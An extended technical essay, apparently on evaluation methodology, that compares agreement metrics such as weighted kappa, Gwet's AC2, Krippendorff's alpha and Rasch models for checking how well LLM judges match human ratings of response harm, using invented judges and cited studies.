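*An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó et al., 2020) proposes a score that doesn't require anyone to choose the spacing between levels. The paper sets three requirements for a metric. First, renumbering the levels without changing their order should not affect the score. Second, moving a prediction closer to the true level should always improve the score. Third, an error should matter more in a small class than in a large one. Exact agreement and rank correlations fail the second requirement, and MAE and weighted kappa fail the first. Of the metrics the paper examines, only the proposed one meets all three.

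Their idea is that two levels are close if few items lie between them. On a scale for reviewing papers, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are far apart if reviewers hardly ever use anything more extreme, but close if most reviewers choose "accept" or "reject". For a response that people put at level h and the judge at level j, the credit is

closeness = −log₂(share of responses between j and h)

The share includes all the responses that people put at level h but only half of those they put at level j. If h and j are the same level, the share includes half of the responses people put there. The final score is the total credit divided by the credit a perfect judge would get.

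In the invented data, correctly scoring one of the ten level 4 responses earns −log₂(0.05), or 4.32. Scoring it as 2 earns 1.74, because 30% of the responses count as lying between the two levels, and scoring it as 0 earns 0.32. The totals are 0.59 for Judge A, 0.87 for B and 0.92 for C.

The measure therefore scores the judge that calls the worst responses harmless higher than the one that scores almost everything a level too high. QWK ranks them in the opposite order. A judge that always answers 0 gets 0.46 on the first measure, not far below A, because that measure doesn't correct for chance.

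Because severe responses are rare, the measure penalizes some errors at the top of the scale heavily. Scoring a level 4 response as 0 loses 4.0 points of credit, while scoring a harmless response as 4 loses 2.25. But rarity is a poor proxy for danger. Scoring a level 4 response as 3 loses 1.58 points, less than the 2.0 lost by scoring a level 1 response as harmless, because few responses lie between the two top levels. If level 3 is a vague outline of an attack and level 4 is a usable plan, most safety teams would want the larger penalty to fall on scoring a level 4 response as 3.

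Amigó and colleagues also tested whether improvements on their measure tracked improvements in accuracy, ordering and sensitivity to small classes. Their measure tracked these better than rival metrics did on simulated data, and it was the best or within 0.01 of the best on six sets of real data. Sakai points out that choosing different reference metrics for these three properties could change the outcome.

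Sakai also could not confirm the finding by Amigó and colleagues that their measure ranks systems consistently. He repeatedly split the tweet topics in half at random and compared the system rankings from the two halves. For the 2016 data, the average Kendall's tau was 0.81 for their measure, 0.96 for the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha and 0.98 for linear weighted kappa. The 2017 averages were closer together, at 0.87, 0.91 and 0.87 in the same order. He recommends using linear weighted kappa and ordinal alpha together. Ordinal alpha also takes its distances from the data, and gives 0.71 for Judge A, 0.62 for B and 0.96 for C.

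Deriving the distances from the data removes one arbitrary choice, but it makes the penalty for an error depend on which responses are in the sample. If a team adds 900 harmless responses to its test set, the distances between all five levels change, even though each level still describes the same harm.

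## Should agreement depend on how common severe harm is?

Most responses from a well-behaved model are harmless, so a random sample contains very few severe ones. Pearson's correlation, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) all depend on base rates, the share of responses at each severity level. A judge that scores the same way on two samples can therefore get a high coefficient on one and a low coefficient on the other. Some statisticians consider this a defect and have proposed replacements, while others think an agreement coefficient should depend on base rates.

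In the invented data, people put 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 responses at levels 0 to 4. Ordinary traffic might look more like 94, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The next table changes only this mix. Judge A still adds a level to almost everything, and Judge C still scores level 4 responses as 2.

| | A, original mix | A, mostly harmless | C, original mix | C, mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
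| Mean squared error | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Variance of human scores | 1.81 | 0.33 | 1.81 | 0.33 |
| Variance of judge scores | 1.36 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| Squared difference of means | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Expected squared error | 3.98 | 1.58 | 2.94 | 0.55 |
| QWK | 0.774 | 0.373 | 0.864 | 0.927 |

QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the squared error expected by chance. Judge A's actual error hardly changes, because it overrates harmless responses as much as mild ones. But its expected error falls by 60%, because both sets of scores now vary much less, so its QWK falls. Judge C makes mistakes only at level 4, and the new sample has one level 4 response instead of ten, so its actual error falls to a tenth of what it was. Its expected error falls only to about a fifth, so its QWK rises.

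Judge A's lower QWK is fair if the team wants to use its ratings unadjusted, since it labels no responses harmless when 94 are. Subtracting one level from each rating would raise its QWK to 0.983. Judge C's higher QWK is harder to defend, because it still misses every response at the top severity level. Judge B rates the worst responses as harmless, yet its QWK rises from 0.477 to 0.690 and overtakes A's.

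### High agreement with a kappa near zero

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described two paradoxes. Raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. And when two pairs of raters agree equally often, the pair whose members differ more in how often they use each category can have the higher kappa.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example of the low-kappa paradox. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, and they disagree about the other seven. Their agreement is 94.4%, but their kappa is −0.02. Gwet considers such results counterintuitive.

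The rare category helps explain the negative value. One rater said that two people lacked the trait and the other said that five did, but they never picked the same person. If the rare category were severe harm, the raters would not have agreed on a single case of it. Reporting agreement separately for each category shows this, because the F1 between the two raters is 97% for the common category and zero for the rare one.

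*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) defends kappa's dependence on base rates. If two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items, they must agree on at least 80% of them, and they would agree on 82% if their ratings were statistically independent. So 80% agreement is the worst possible result here, although it would be respectable if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

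A sample with little variation can't show that a judge tells severe responses from harmless ones. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies AI harms through social media comments, kappa fell to 0.000 where one annotator gave every item the same answer. The annotator may have been right nearly every time, but someone who hadn't read the items could have given the same answers. A kappa of zero fairly summarizes that evidence, but it doesn't show that the annotator was careless.

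A reported kappa of zero is sometimes only a convention. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 if the raters use more than one category, but if they use only one, the formula divides zero by zero. "Undefined" would therefore be more accurate than 0.00.

### Raters with different habits

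The other paradox also has a reasonable explanation. With the cut-off at level 3, people flag 20 of the original 100 invented responses. Judge A flags those 20 plus 20 others, so it agrees with people on 80% of responses and has a kappa of 0.55. A judge that flagged 20 responses, only ten of which people also flagged, would agree on 80% too, but its kappa would be 0.38. Kappa favours Judge A even though it flags responses at a rate further from people's, but Judge A also separates harmful from harmless responses better.

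Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, objects that kappa doesn't separate out the disagreement that is unavoidable when raters flag responses at different rates. A judge that flags 40 responses when people flag 20 must disagree with them on at least 20. Safak's agreement score measures where the observed agreement falls between the lowest and highest values possible at those rates. Judge A's agreement is the highest possible, so its score is 1.

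That score is useful for deciding whether a judge is worth recalibrating, but it overrates a judge already in use, because reviewers still have to read Judge A's 20 false alarms. Cohen made a similar point in 1960, writing that forced disagreement has the same bad consequences as any other.

### Gwet's AC2

Gwet's AC2 is the main alternative for ordered levels, and Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend it with quadratic weights. It extends AC1, a coefficient for unordered categories. Gwet defines chance agreement as agreement on items where at least one rater guessed.

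Gwet estimates the share of items with a guess from how evenly the ratings are spread, because nobody can observe which items those are. For yes-or-no ratings, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two raters' shares of "yes" ratings. Gwet assumes that the raters agree on half of these items, so AC1's chance term is 2p(1 − p).

AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. *PrivDev* (2026), for example, uses the same quadratic weights as QWK, expressed as credit instead of penalties. The formula is

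AC2 = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = W / [K(K − 1)] × Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Here Pₒ is the average credit, K is the number of levels, pₖ is the average share of ratings at level k, and W is the sum of the credits in all K² cells of the confusion matrix. With five levels and quadratic weights, W is 18.75. When nearly all ratings are at one level, kappa's chance term approaches 1, but AC2's approaches 0, so AC2 stays close to Pₒ.

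Researchers often choose AC2 in this situation. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning, uses it because quality ratings cluster near the top of a five-point scale, and kappa can then be low even when the ratings are nearly identical. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) gives a similar reason for using it on ratings from people and language models.

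| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK, original mix | 0.774 | 0.477 | 0.864 |
| AC2, original mix | 0.787 | 0.705 | 0.922 |
| QWK, mostly harmless | 0.373 | 0.690 | 0.927 |
| AC2, mostly harmless | 0.873 | 0.989 | 0.997 |

AC2 is higher on the mostly harmless mix for all three judges. Judge B gets 0.989 while scoring the only level 4 response as harmless, and a judge that always answers 0 gets 0.977. High values like these are weak evidence that a judge can find severe harm.

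Vach and Gerke trace the problem to AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p). This is the probability that two raters disagree if they rate independently and each says "yes" with probability p. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given agreement rate it rises as the ratings become more lopsided. In the example with 90% "yes" and the lowest possible agreement, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also cite other researchers who noted that AC2, too, can be high when the ratings are unrelated.

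AC1's estimate of guessing is also questionable. If half the ratings are "yes", 4p(1 − p) is 1, which implies that raters guessed on every item. But the ratings may be balanced only because the team chose equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Gwet argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa, but Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measured the bias against a "true" value defined within AC1's own model.

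The usual verbal labels add to the confusion. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that one pair of raters diagnosing personality disorders had a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate" agreement, and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial" agreement. The labels were meant for kappa, and Vach and Gerke argue against applying them to AC1. A safer practice is to report AC1 next to kappa, as *DistressBench* (2026) does for chatbots that support people in crisis. Some of its criteria are met 90% of the time and others only 5%.

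### Two safety studies on imbalance

Two safety studies from 2026 disagree about how kappa handles imbalanced labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of chatbots and psychosis, preferred kappa to F1 because its researchers expected mostly "no" verdicts and considered kappa robust to imbalance. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues warn that imbalance can deflate kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, so they also report raw agreement (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026).

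The psychosis team was right to avoid rewarding a judge that always answers "no", but such a judge scores zero on both kappa and F1. When "no" is very common, the two metrics are nearly equal. At a cut-off of 3, adding 900 harmless responses raises Judge B's kappa from 0.615 to 0.662 and leaves its F1 at 0.667. Kappa has an advantage over F1 when most answers are "yes", because a judge that always answers "yes" then gets a high F1 but a kappa of zero.

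Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six models judge responses on six yes-or-no questions, including whether the response was a refusal, then repeated the test with the same responses in five other languages. On 300 queries about automated decisions and regulated advice, where refusals were rare, the refusal verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time for Command-A and 99.88% for Gemini, but Command-A's alpha was 0.00 and Gemini's was 0.86.

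A handful of verdicts can produce this difference. Each judge gave about 1,800 verdicts on the question. If only one is "yes", the match rate is 99.89% and alpha is exactly zero. If seven are "yes", six of them on the same response, the match rate is nearly the same but alpha is 0.86. Neither alpha is good evidence of how consistently the judge recognises refusals.

On queries about violence and other overt harms, where refusals were common, Command-A's match rate was lower, at 95.97%, but its alpha was 0.91. The earlier alpha of zero therefore came from the sample, not from an inability to recognise refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues are right to report both numbers and to warn that raw agreement alone can greatly overstate consistency. But a low alpha on a lopsided sample can be misread as evidence that the judge is unreliable, when it mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

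Imbalance doesn't explain every low coefficient. When the six judges assessed the safety of the English advice responses, their verdicts matched only 73.77% of the time and alpha was −0.04, which is substantial disagreement by either measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, unlike the other judges.

### Correlation when scores bunch together

Correlation has a similar weakness, called range restriction. When the items hardly differ, small errors can scramble their order. Suppose a judge's scores equal the human scores plus random error with a standard deviation of half a level. Ignoring the scale's upper and lower limits, the judge's Pearson correlation with the human scores would be about 0.94 on the original mix and 0.76 on the mostly harmless one.

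Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, attribute a weak result to this effect. Sixteen managers and a Claude judge rated ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5. For actionability (how easily a manager could act on the advice), the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and the managers' average ratings was 0.530 (p = 0.115). The judge's ratings averaged 4.10 and the managers' averaged 4.61, and these high averages left little variation to correlate.

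This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The managers' average was even higher for adherence to constraints, at 4.66, yet the correlation there was 0.898. The judge's average on that criterion was only 3.20, so its scores may have had more room to vary. Checking this would require knowing the spread of both sets of scores, because an average near the maximum is only indirect evidence of a narrow range.

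Ten decisions is also a small sample. Fisher's transformation gives rough 95% intervals of −0.15 to 0.87 for actionability and 0.62 to 0.98 for constraint adherence. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

### Oversampling and reweighting

A random sample of 100 responses from the mostly harmless traffic would contain about one at level 4, so a team has to seek out severe harm. It can't select responses by the level people would give them, because people haven't rated them yet. It could have the judge score all the traffic, then send people an equal number of responses from each judge level.

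This works badly for Judge B, whose misses are among the responses it scores 0. Only one in 95 of those is at level 4, so a sample of 20 has a 19% chance of including at least one. The team should also look for severe responses in ways that don't depend on the judge, such as a second model, user reports or deliberate attacks on the chatbot.

Oversampling changes the mix of responses, so a coefficient calculated directly from the sample no longer describes agreement on ordinary traffic. To correct for this, the team weights each response by its group's share of the traffic divided by that group's share of the sample, and uses these weights to calculate the means, variances and errors.

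The original 100 invented responses can serve as an example, because they contain far more severe harm than the mostly harmless traffic. Each of the 40 harmless responses gets a weight of 0.94 / 0.40, or 2.35, and each of the other 60 gets 0.1. The weighted QWK is 0.373 for Judge A and 0.927 for Judge C, the same as on the mostly harmless sample. Using the original responses has the advantage of basing the estimate of each judge's behaviour at level 4 on ten responses instead of one.

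Large weights also magnify the effect of single errors. If Judge C scored one of the 40 harmless responses as 4, its unweighted QWK would fall from 0.864 to 0.813, and its weighted QWK from 0.927 to 0.54. An oversample therefore still needs many harmless responses.

The weights must match how the team chose the sample. If the team sampled by judge score, it knows each score's share of the traffic and can use that share as the weight. Responses from deliberate attacks have no natural share of traffic, so they belong in a separate table. Publishing the full confusion matrix, with the number of responses at each human-rated severity level, lets readers recalculate the coefficient for a mix of severity levels closer to their own.

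### Bootstrap intervals by item

When a sample is lopsided, the agreement coefficient can depend on one or two responses, so it needs a bootstrap interval. The responses are redrawn with replacement thousands of times, the coefficient is recalculated each time, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

On the mostly harmless sample, about 37% of the draws would leave out the only level 4 response, making Judge B look perfect. In about 8%, that response would appear three or more times. Three copies would lower B's QWK from 0.690 to about 0.42 if the counts at levels 1 to 3 stayed the same. The resulting wide interval is a useful warning. But if the original sample had no level 4 responses, no draw could contain one, and the interval would not show how the judge handles them. If a team fixed the number of responses from each group, it should draw separately within each group.

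The psychosis study's 448 yes-or-no judgments come from seven questions about 64 responses to only 16 user messages. Judgments about the same message are probably related, so the bootstrap should draw whole messages and keep all 28 judgments attached to each. If judgments about the same message had a correlation of just 0.1, the 448 would estimate an average about as precisely as 121 independent judgments. The study ran each judge with 25 random seeds, which measures variation in the judge's output but not variation from the choice of messages.

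Cicchetti and Fleiss found in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* that the standard error formula for weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of levels. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee a narrow confidence interval, and a sample of 100 cases may still include only one severe response.

### Comparing coefficients across data sets

Gwet's analysis shows how much base rates alone can change kappa. Suppose two raters each classify 90% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones correctly, and make errors independently. They agree on 82% of responses however common harm is, but their kappa is 0.64 if half the responses are harmful, 0.39 if 10% are, and 0.07 if 1% are. A ranking by published kappa could therefore place these raters anywhere from first to last, depending on how common harm was in the responses they rated.

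Kappa's decline partly reflects flags becoming less reliable as harm becomes rarer. When 1% of responses are harmful, only about 8% of those each rater flags are truly harmful. But kappa depends on both the raters and how common harm is. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends considering an alternative such as AC1 once one category exceeds 60% of cases. That threshold is too low for these raters, whose kappa at 60% is still 0.63.

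To compare two judges, a team should run both on the same responses and use the same bootstrap draws, so that it can calculate an interval for the difference in agreement. The mix of severity levels should still resemble the intended use, because Judge A scores higher than Judge B on the original mix but lower on the mostly harmless one.

Reweighting two published confusion matrices to the same mix of severity levels helps when a shared test is impossible, but it assumes that the judges' error rates at each level would stay the same, which may not be true. A harmless response to a deliberate attack might be a careful refusal that quotes the dangerous request, while one from ordinary traffic might be a recipe, which is much easier to score as 0.

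## Which human ratings to compare with, and how much agreement is enough?

*Beyond the Flag*, the study of suicide-risk posts, took all its human ratings from one psychiatrist. *Rating the Raters* compared language models with the median rating for each of 70 online comments, each rated by more than 200 people. The same judge would get different coefficients from these two designs, because one person's ratings contain more error than a median does. A team can compare its judge with one expert, the average of several raters, each rater in turn, or a statistical model that uses everyone's ratings to estimate how severe each response is.

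Using one expert's ratings costs the least, and is reasonable if that expert sets the policy the judge has to apply. But when the judge and the expert disagree, the data can't show which of them was wrong, or how closely a second expert would have matched the first.

If three people score a response 0, 0 and 4, the median is 0 and the mean is 1.3. The median ignores the 4, even though that person may have spotted a dangerous detail the others missed, and the mean is a score that nobody gave. MIT's reviewers discussed their disagreements until they settled on a rating, which gives a reviewer the chance to point out such a detail. A team that does this should keep the ratings from before the discussion, since it needs them to measure how much the reviewers disagreed.

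### Why judges match averages better than people match one another

Suppose each person's rating is the true severity plus an independent error, and severity and error each have a variance of 1. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50. Averaging k people's ratings cuts the error variance to 1/k, so the correlation between another person's rating and the average is 1 / √[2 × (1 + 1/k)].

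| Correlation with | One person | Average of five people |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A judge whose errors are as large as a person's | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A judge that makes no errors | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Comparing the judge's 0.65 with the 0.50 between two people would make the judge look better than a person, when it is exactly as noisy as one. The fair comparison leaves out each person in turn and measures how well that person's ratings match the average of the others'. The MATRI chatbot researchers did this with their maternal-health experts.

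The table also shows that a flawless judge reaches only 0.71 against a single expert, so a mediocre coefficient may be due to the expert's errors rather than the judge's. Averaging several experts' ratings removes only independent errors. If the rubric leads every expert to overlook one kind of harm, the average rating won't reflect that harm, and a judge that also overlooks it will score well.

### Krippendorff's alpha

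Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if they don't all rate the same responses. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same response, and Dₑ is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the data, whichever responses they belong to. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that ratings of the same response are no closer than ratings picked at random.

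Alpha calculates Dₒ from pairs of ratings of the same response. A response with m ratings has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, each weighted by 1/(m − 1), so the response counts in proportion to its number of ratings. A response with only one rating has no pairs and drops out. Alpha can therefore be calculated even when some ratings are missing.

The ordinal version defines the distance between two levels as the number of ratings at the levels between them, plus half of the ratings at each of the two levels. Judge C scores the ten worst responses as 2. Pooling its scores with the human scores gives 80, 40, 50, 20 and 10 ratings at levels 0 to 4. The distance from level 2 to level 4 is 25 + 20 + 5, or 50. The distance from level 0 to level 2 is 40 + 40 + 25, or 105. The metric squares these distances, so scoring a moderate response as harmless counts 4.4 times as much as scoring one of the worst responses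 as moderate.

The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha bases the distance between two levels on how many ratings fall in and between them. This is a poor fit for harm, where the top levels are usually rare. The interval version uses the difference in levels instead. With two raters, it comes close to quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). For example, Judge A, which scores almost everything one level too high, gets an interval alpha of 0.75 and a QWK of 0.77.

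### The judge as one more rater

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) tests how much the choice of reference matters. Its data concern software, not harm, but the ratings are ordinal and several people rated each item. Three people had rated each of 1,163 summaries of computer code. Six had rated 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes on a change, on how well they described what changed and why. Nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. For each task, the paper uses the judge that did best in the original study, which was GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

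| Ordinal alpha | Commit messages: why | Commit messages: what | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and the median of all raters | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| All raters with one another | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Left-out rater and the median of the rest | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Judge and one rater, on average | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Two raters, on average | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The first two rows show the comparison that papers usually make, and the judge seems to do better than the humans in two of the three columns. In the third row, the humans also get the advantage of a pooled target, and they do better than the judge in every column. The last two rows don't use pooling and treat the judge as one more member of the panel. The humans do better there too, although the readability gap could be due to chance because there are only 124 pieces of code.

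Newer judges did not clearly improve on the original ones. He et al. also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several agents. Each of the five agreed with the human median more closely than the original judge did in at most four of nine comparisons.

### Responses on which people disagree

A single coefficient can also hide how much agreement varies within a data set. He and colleagues sorted the items by how closely the raters agreed. On half of the commit messages, the six ratings for "why" differed by two levels or more. For those messages, GPT-4's alpha with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was 0.40. Most of GPT-4's apparent advantage came from pooling the human ratings into a median, since a left-out rater reached 0.57 with the median of the others.

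Sorting items by rater disagreement makes the comparison misleading in another way, which leaving out a rater doesn't fix. When all three raters gave a code summary different scores for content, their alpha with one another was near zero, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha with their median was above 0.4. The raters' alpha was low on these summaries because they were selected for disagreement among those three people, without regard to GPT-4-turbo's scores.

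To measure this effect, He and colleagues scored one of the three human raters as if that person were an automated judge, and used disagreement between the other two to pick out the contested summaries. This rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The procedure therefore makes an ordinary human rater look superhuman too.

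The commit messages had six raters, which allowed a cleaner check: three identified the contested items and the other three supplied the ratings. With this split, GPT-4's lead on "why" shrank to 0.03. Teams that report results separately for contested responses should split their raters the same way if they have six.

He and colleagues also propose a summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which random scoring gets 0 and a typical human gets 1. It gives more weight to items on which people agree, and none to an item rated 1, 3 and 5. This weighting makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise, but it is risky for harm, because a response that people score 0, 2 and 4 may be one that only the most knowledgeable rater understood.

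### A model of all the raters

When each person rates only a few responses, a response's average rating depends on who rated it. Three strict raters will make a response look worse than three lenient raters would. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate the strictness of each rater and the severity of each response together.

The Measuring Hate Speech data set, which *Rating the Raters* uses, needs such a model because 11,143 people shared out its 50,070 comments, answering the ten questions about each. The model is

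log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = c − q − b − sₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives answer k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer. A more hateful comment (higher c) makes the stronger answer more likely, while higher values of the other three terms make it less likely. q is the question's difficulty, which is higher for genocide than for insults. b is how hateful something must seem before the rater calls it hateful, and sₖ is the added difficulty of choosing answer k over the next milder one. The paper calls b "severity", which is confusing here because a rater with a high b flags fewer comments.

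To compare nine language models with people, the researchers fixed c and q at the values estimated from human ratings and then estimated each model's bar. All nine bars were lower than the median person's. GPT-5.4's was closest, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B's was furthest, at −1.27. On the same comment and question, that difference makes Llama's odds of choosing the stronger of two neighbouring answers about three times GPT-5.4's.

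The usual agreement figures barely showed this. On all ten questions, the models' mean QWK with the median human rating was higher than the alpha among people, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.81. The models aren't necessarily better than people, since the median of 200 ratings contains hardly any individual error.

| Question | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Models' mean QWK with the median person |
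|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Dehumanization | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech overall | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The bottom row shows that the models agreed with one another about hate speech much more than people did. But this was the question where they matched the median person least well, so their shared standard differed from the human one. By the Rasch estimates, they applied the general label "hate speech" too readily, even after accounting for their low threshold overall, but were generally less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanizing or as a call for violence or genocide. For example, 75% of people and 11% of models labeled one comment about violence against disabled people a call for mass killing, though roughly 88% of both groups labeled it violent.

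Other differences depended on the comment's target and the questionnaire's layout. All nine models set a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than for comments in general, and most set a higher one for comments about gay people. Asking the questions in reverse order nearly halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of moving up to a stronger answer. Although the models' alpha for violence was a respectable 0.76, their five answers to that question did not behave like an ordered scale, because the estimated step to a stronger answer was sometimes smaller than the step before it.

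Simpler methods can do much of this. If the raters and the judge all scored the same responses, a team could calculate signed bias for each question and each target group. The Rasch model is worth the extra work when different people rated different responses. It assumes that all the questions measure one underlying quality. That may be roughly true for hatefulness, but it probably isn't for a scale that covers both privacy leaks and weapon instructions.

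### What a low kappa can't explain

A judge might get a low kappa because small changes to its prompt alter its scores, because it measures quality imprecisely, because it spaces the levels differently from people, or because it is judging something else. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) try to tell these causes apart with a model related to Rasch's in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They gave seven judges the same prompts with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, and treated each version of a prompt like a separate exam question about the same item.

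The first check is whether a judge's use of the scale stays stable across the versions. The second is marginal reliability, the share of variation in the estimated quality scores that isn't estimation error. A judge could pass one check and fail the other. When rating the factual consistency of summaries, GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.88, well above the required 0.70, but its instability was 0.92, against a limit of 0.10. When rating whether dialogue was understandable, all seven judges fell below the required reliability, scoring between 0.34 and 0.53.

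Comparing the judges with people separated the remaining two causes. On text, the judges' quality estimates generally rose with the human scores but were spaced differently, which rescaling might fix. On some image tasks, the estimates did not rise steadily with the human scores, and correlations for individual images were close to zero. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges were assessing different aspects of the images than people were, which rescaling would not fix.

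A single kappa between judge and human can't distinguish sensitivity to prompt wording, a mismatched scale and poor ranking. Two familiar coefficients can largely separate these problems. A kappa between the judge's own scores on two versions of the prompt measures sensitivity to wording, and splitting Lin's coefficient into its correlation and its bias factor separates a mismatched scale from poor ranking.

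### Verbal bands and the 0.70 rule

Suppose a team has chosen a reference and a metric, and the judge scores 0.74. To interpret such scores, many papers use labels that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. They called a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. But they described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example.

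The labels for kappa don't account for the choice of weights, the number of levels or the mix of severities. Judge B scores the ten worst responses as harmless, yet its agreement with people is "almost perfect" by unweighted kappa, "substantial" with linear weights and "moderate" with quadratic weights. These labels therefore don't show whether a judge is safe to use.

The 0.70 rule from essay scoring at least guides a decision. The usual argument for it is that, at a correlation of 0.70, one set of scores accounts for about half of the variance in the other. Requiring half is a convention too, and it suits a setting in which a human also reads the essay and a typical mistake lowers a student's score by one mark.

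Neither condition holds for a judge that filters responses on its own. Judge A and Judge C both pass the 0.70 rule, but Judge A never rates a response as harmless and Judge C never rates one as level 4. A judge should also pass only if its whole confidence interval lies above 0.70. A QWK of 0.74 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.84 doesn't show that the judge meets the standard.

The essay-scoring framework also requires that the system's agreement with a human be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. This relative test accounts for how hard the task is. If two experts reach only 0.55 with each other, it makes little sense to demand 0.70 from a judge. If they reach 0.95, a judge at 0.70 is much worse than another expert.

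### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with humans into a formal test of whether a judge can replace a rater. It works like this:

1. At least three people and the judge score the same responses, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The team leaves out one person. For each response, it measures how close the judge's score is to the remaining people's scores, and how close the left-out person's score is.
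3. It counts the share of responses on which the judge was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the saving from using a judge. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
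5. The team repeats this for each person and corrects the results for multiple testing.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For ordinal scores, step 2 can either count exact matches with the remaining scores or use the root mean squared difference from them. Suppose three people score a response 1, 2 and 4, and the judge scores it 3. With the third person left out, the remaining scores are 1 and 2. Neither the judge nor the left-out person matches either score, so counting exact matches gives a tie. The root mean squared difference is 1.6 for the judge and 2.5 for the person, so the judge wins. The root mean squared difference is usually better for severity scales because exact matching ignores the size of a miss.

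However, the test uses distance only to decide who wins each response. It then counts wins regardless of their size, which is a serious flaw for scoring harm. Suppose three experts agree completely on 100 invented responses. Judge B ties with them on 90 and loses on the other ten, which it wrongly calls harmless. The experts win or tie on 100% of responses and the judge on 90%, a gap of 0.10, which is within the margin of 0.2. The t statistic is −3.3, so Judge B beats all three experts and passes.

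It would fail with a margin of 0.15 or less. The margin is largest for experts because they cost the most, but teams usually hire experts because mistakes are serious, which is a reason for a smaller margin.

The test doesn't correct for chance either. Calderon and colleagues rank judges by the average of the shares from step 3, which they interpret as the probability that a judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. On ratings of news summaries, Mistral 7B had the highest probability of six models, 0.62, despite a Pearson correlation of 0.12 with the human ratings. GPT-4o had a probability of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to lopsided ratings and suggest a correction for such data. On most of their other data sets, the same model scored highest on both measures.

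For tasks with only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the judge with non-experts by measuring how well each matches the expert. The non-experts' scores give context for the judge's score, but the judge can pass easily if the non-experts match the expert poorly.

### A margin below human agreement

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replace the count of wins with a change in Krippendorff's alpha. The procedure resamples the responses many times. Each time it draws three human ratings per response, replaces one of them at random with the judge's score, and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by less than the margin

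margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

for panels of three. When people's alpha is 0.70, the judge may lower it by 0.03, and when it is 0.90, by only 0.01. Judge B would fail against the three experts who agree completely, since the margin would be zero. The people also don't all need to rate the same responses.

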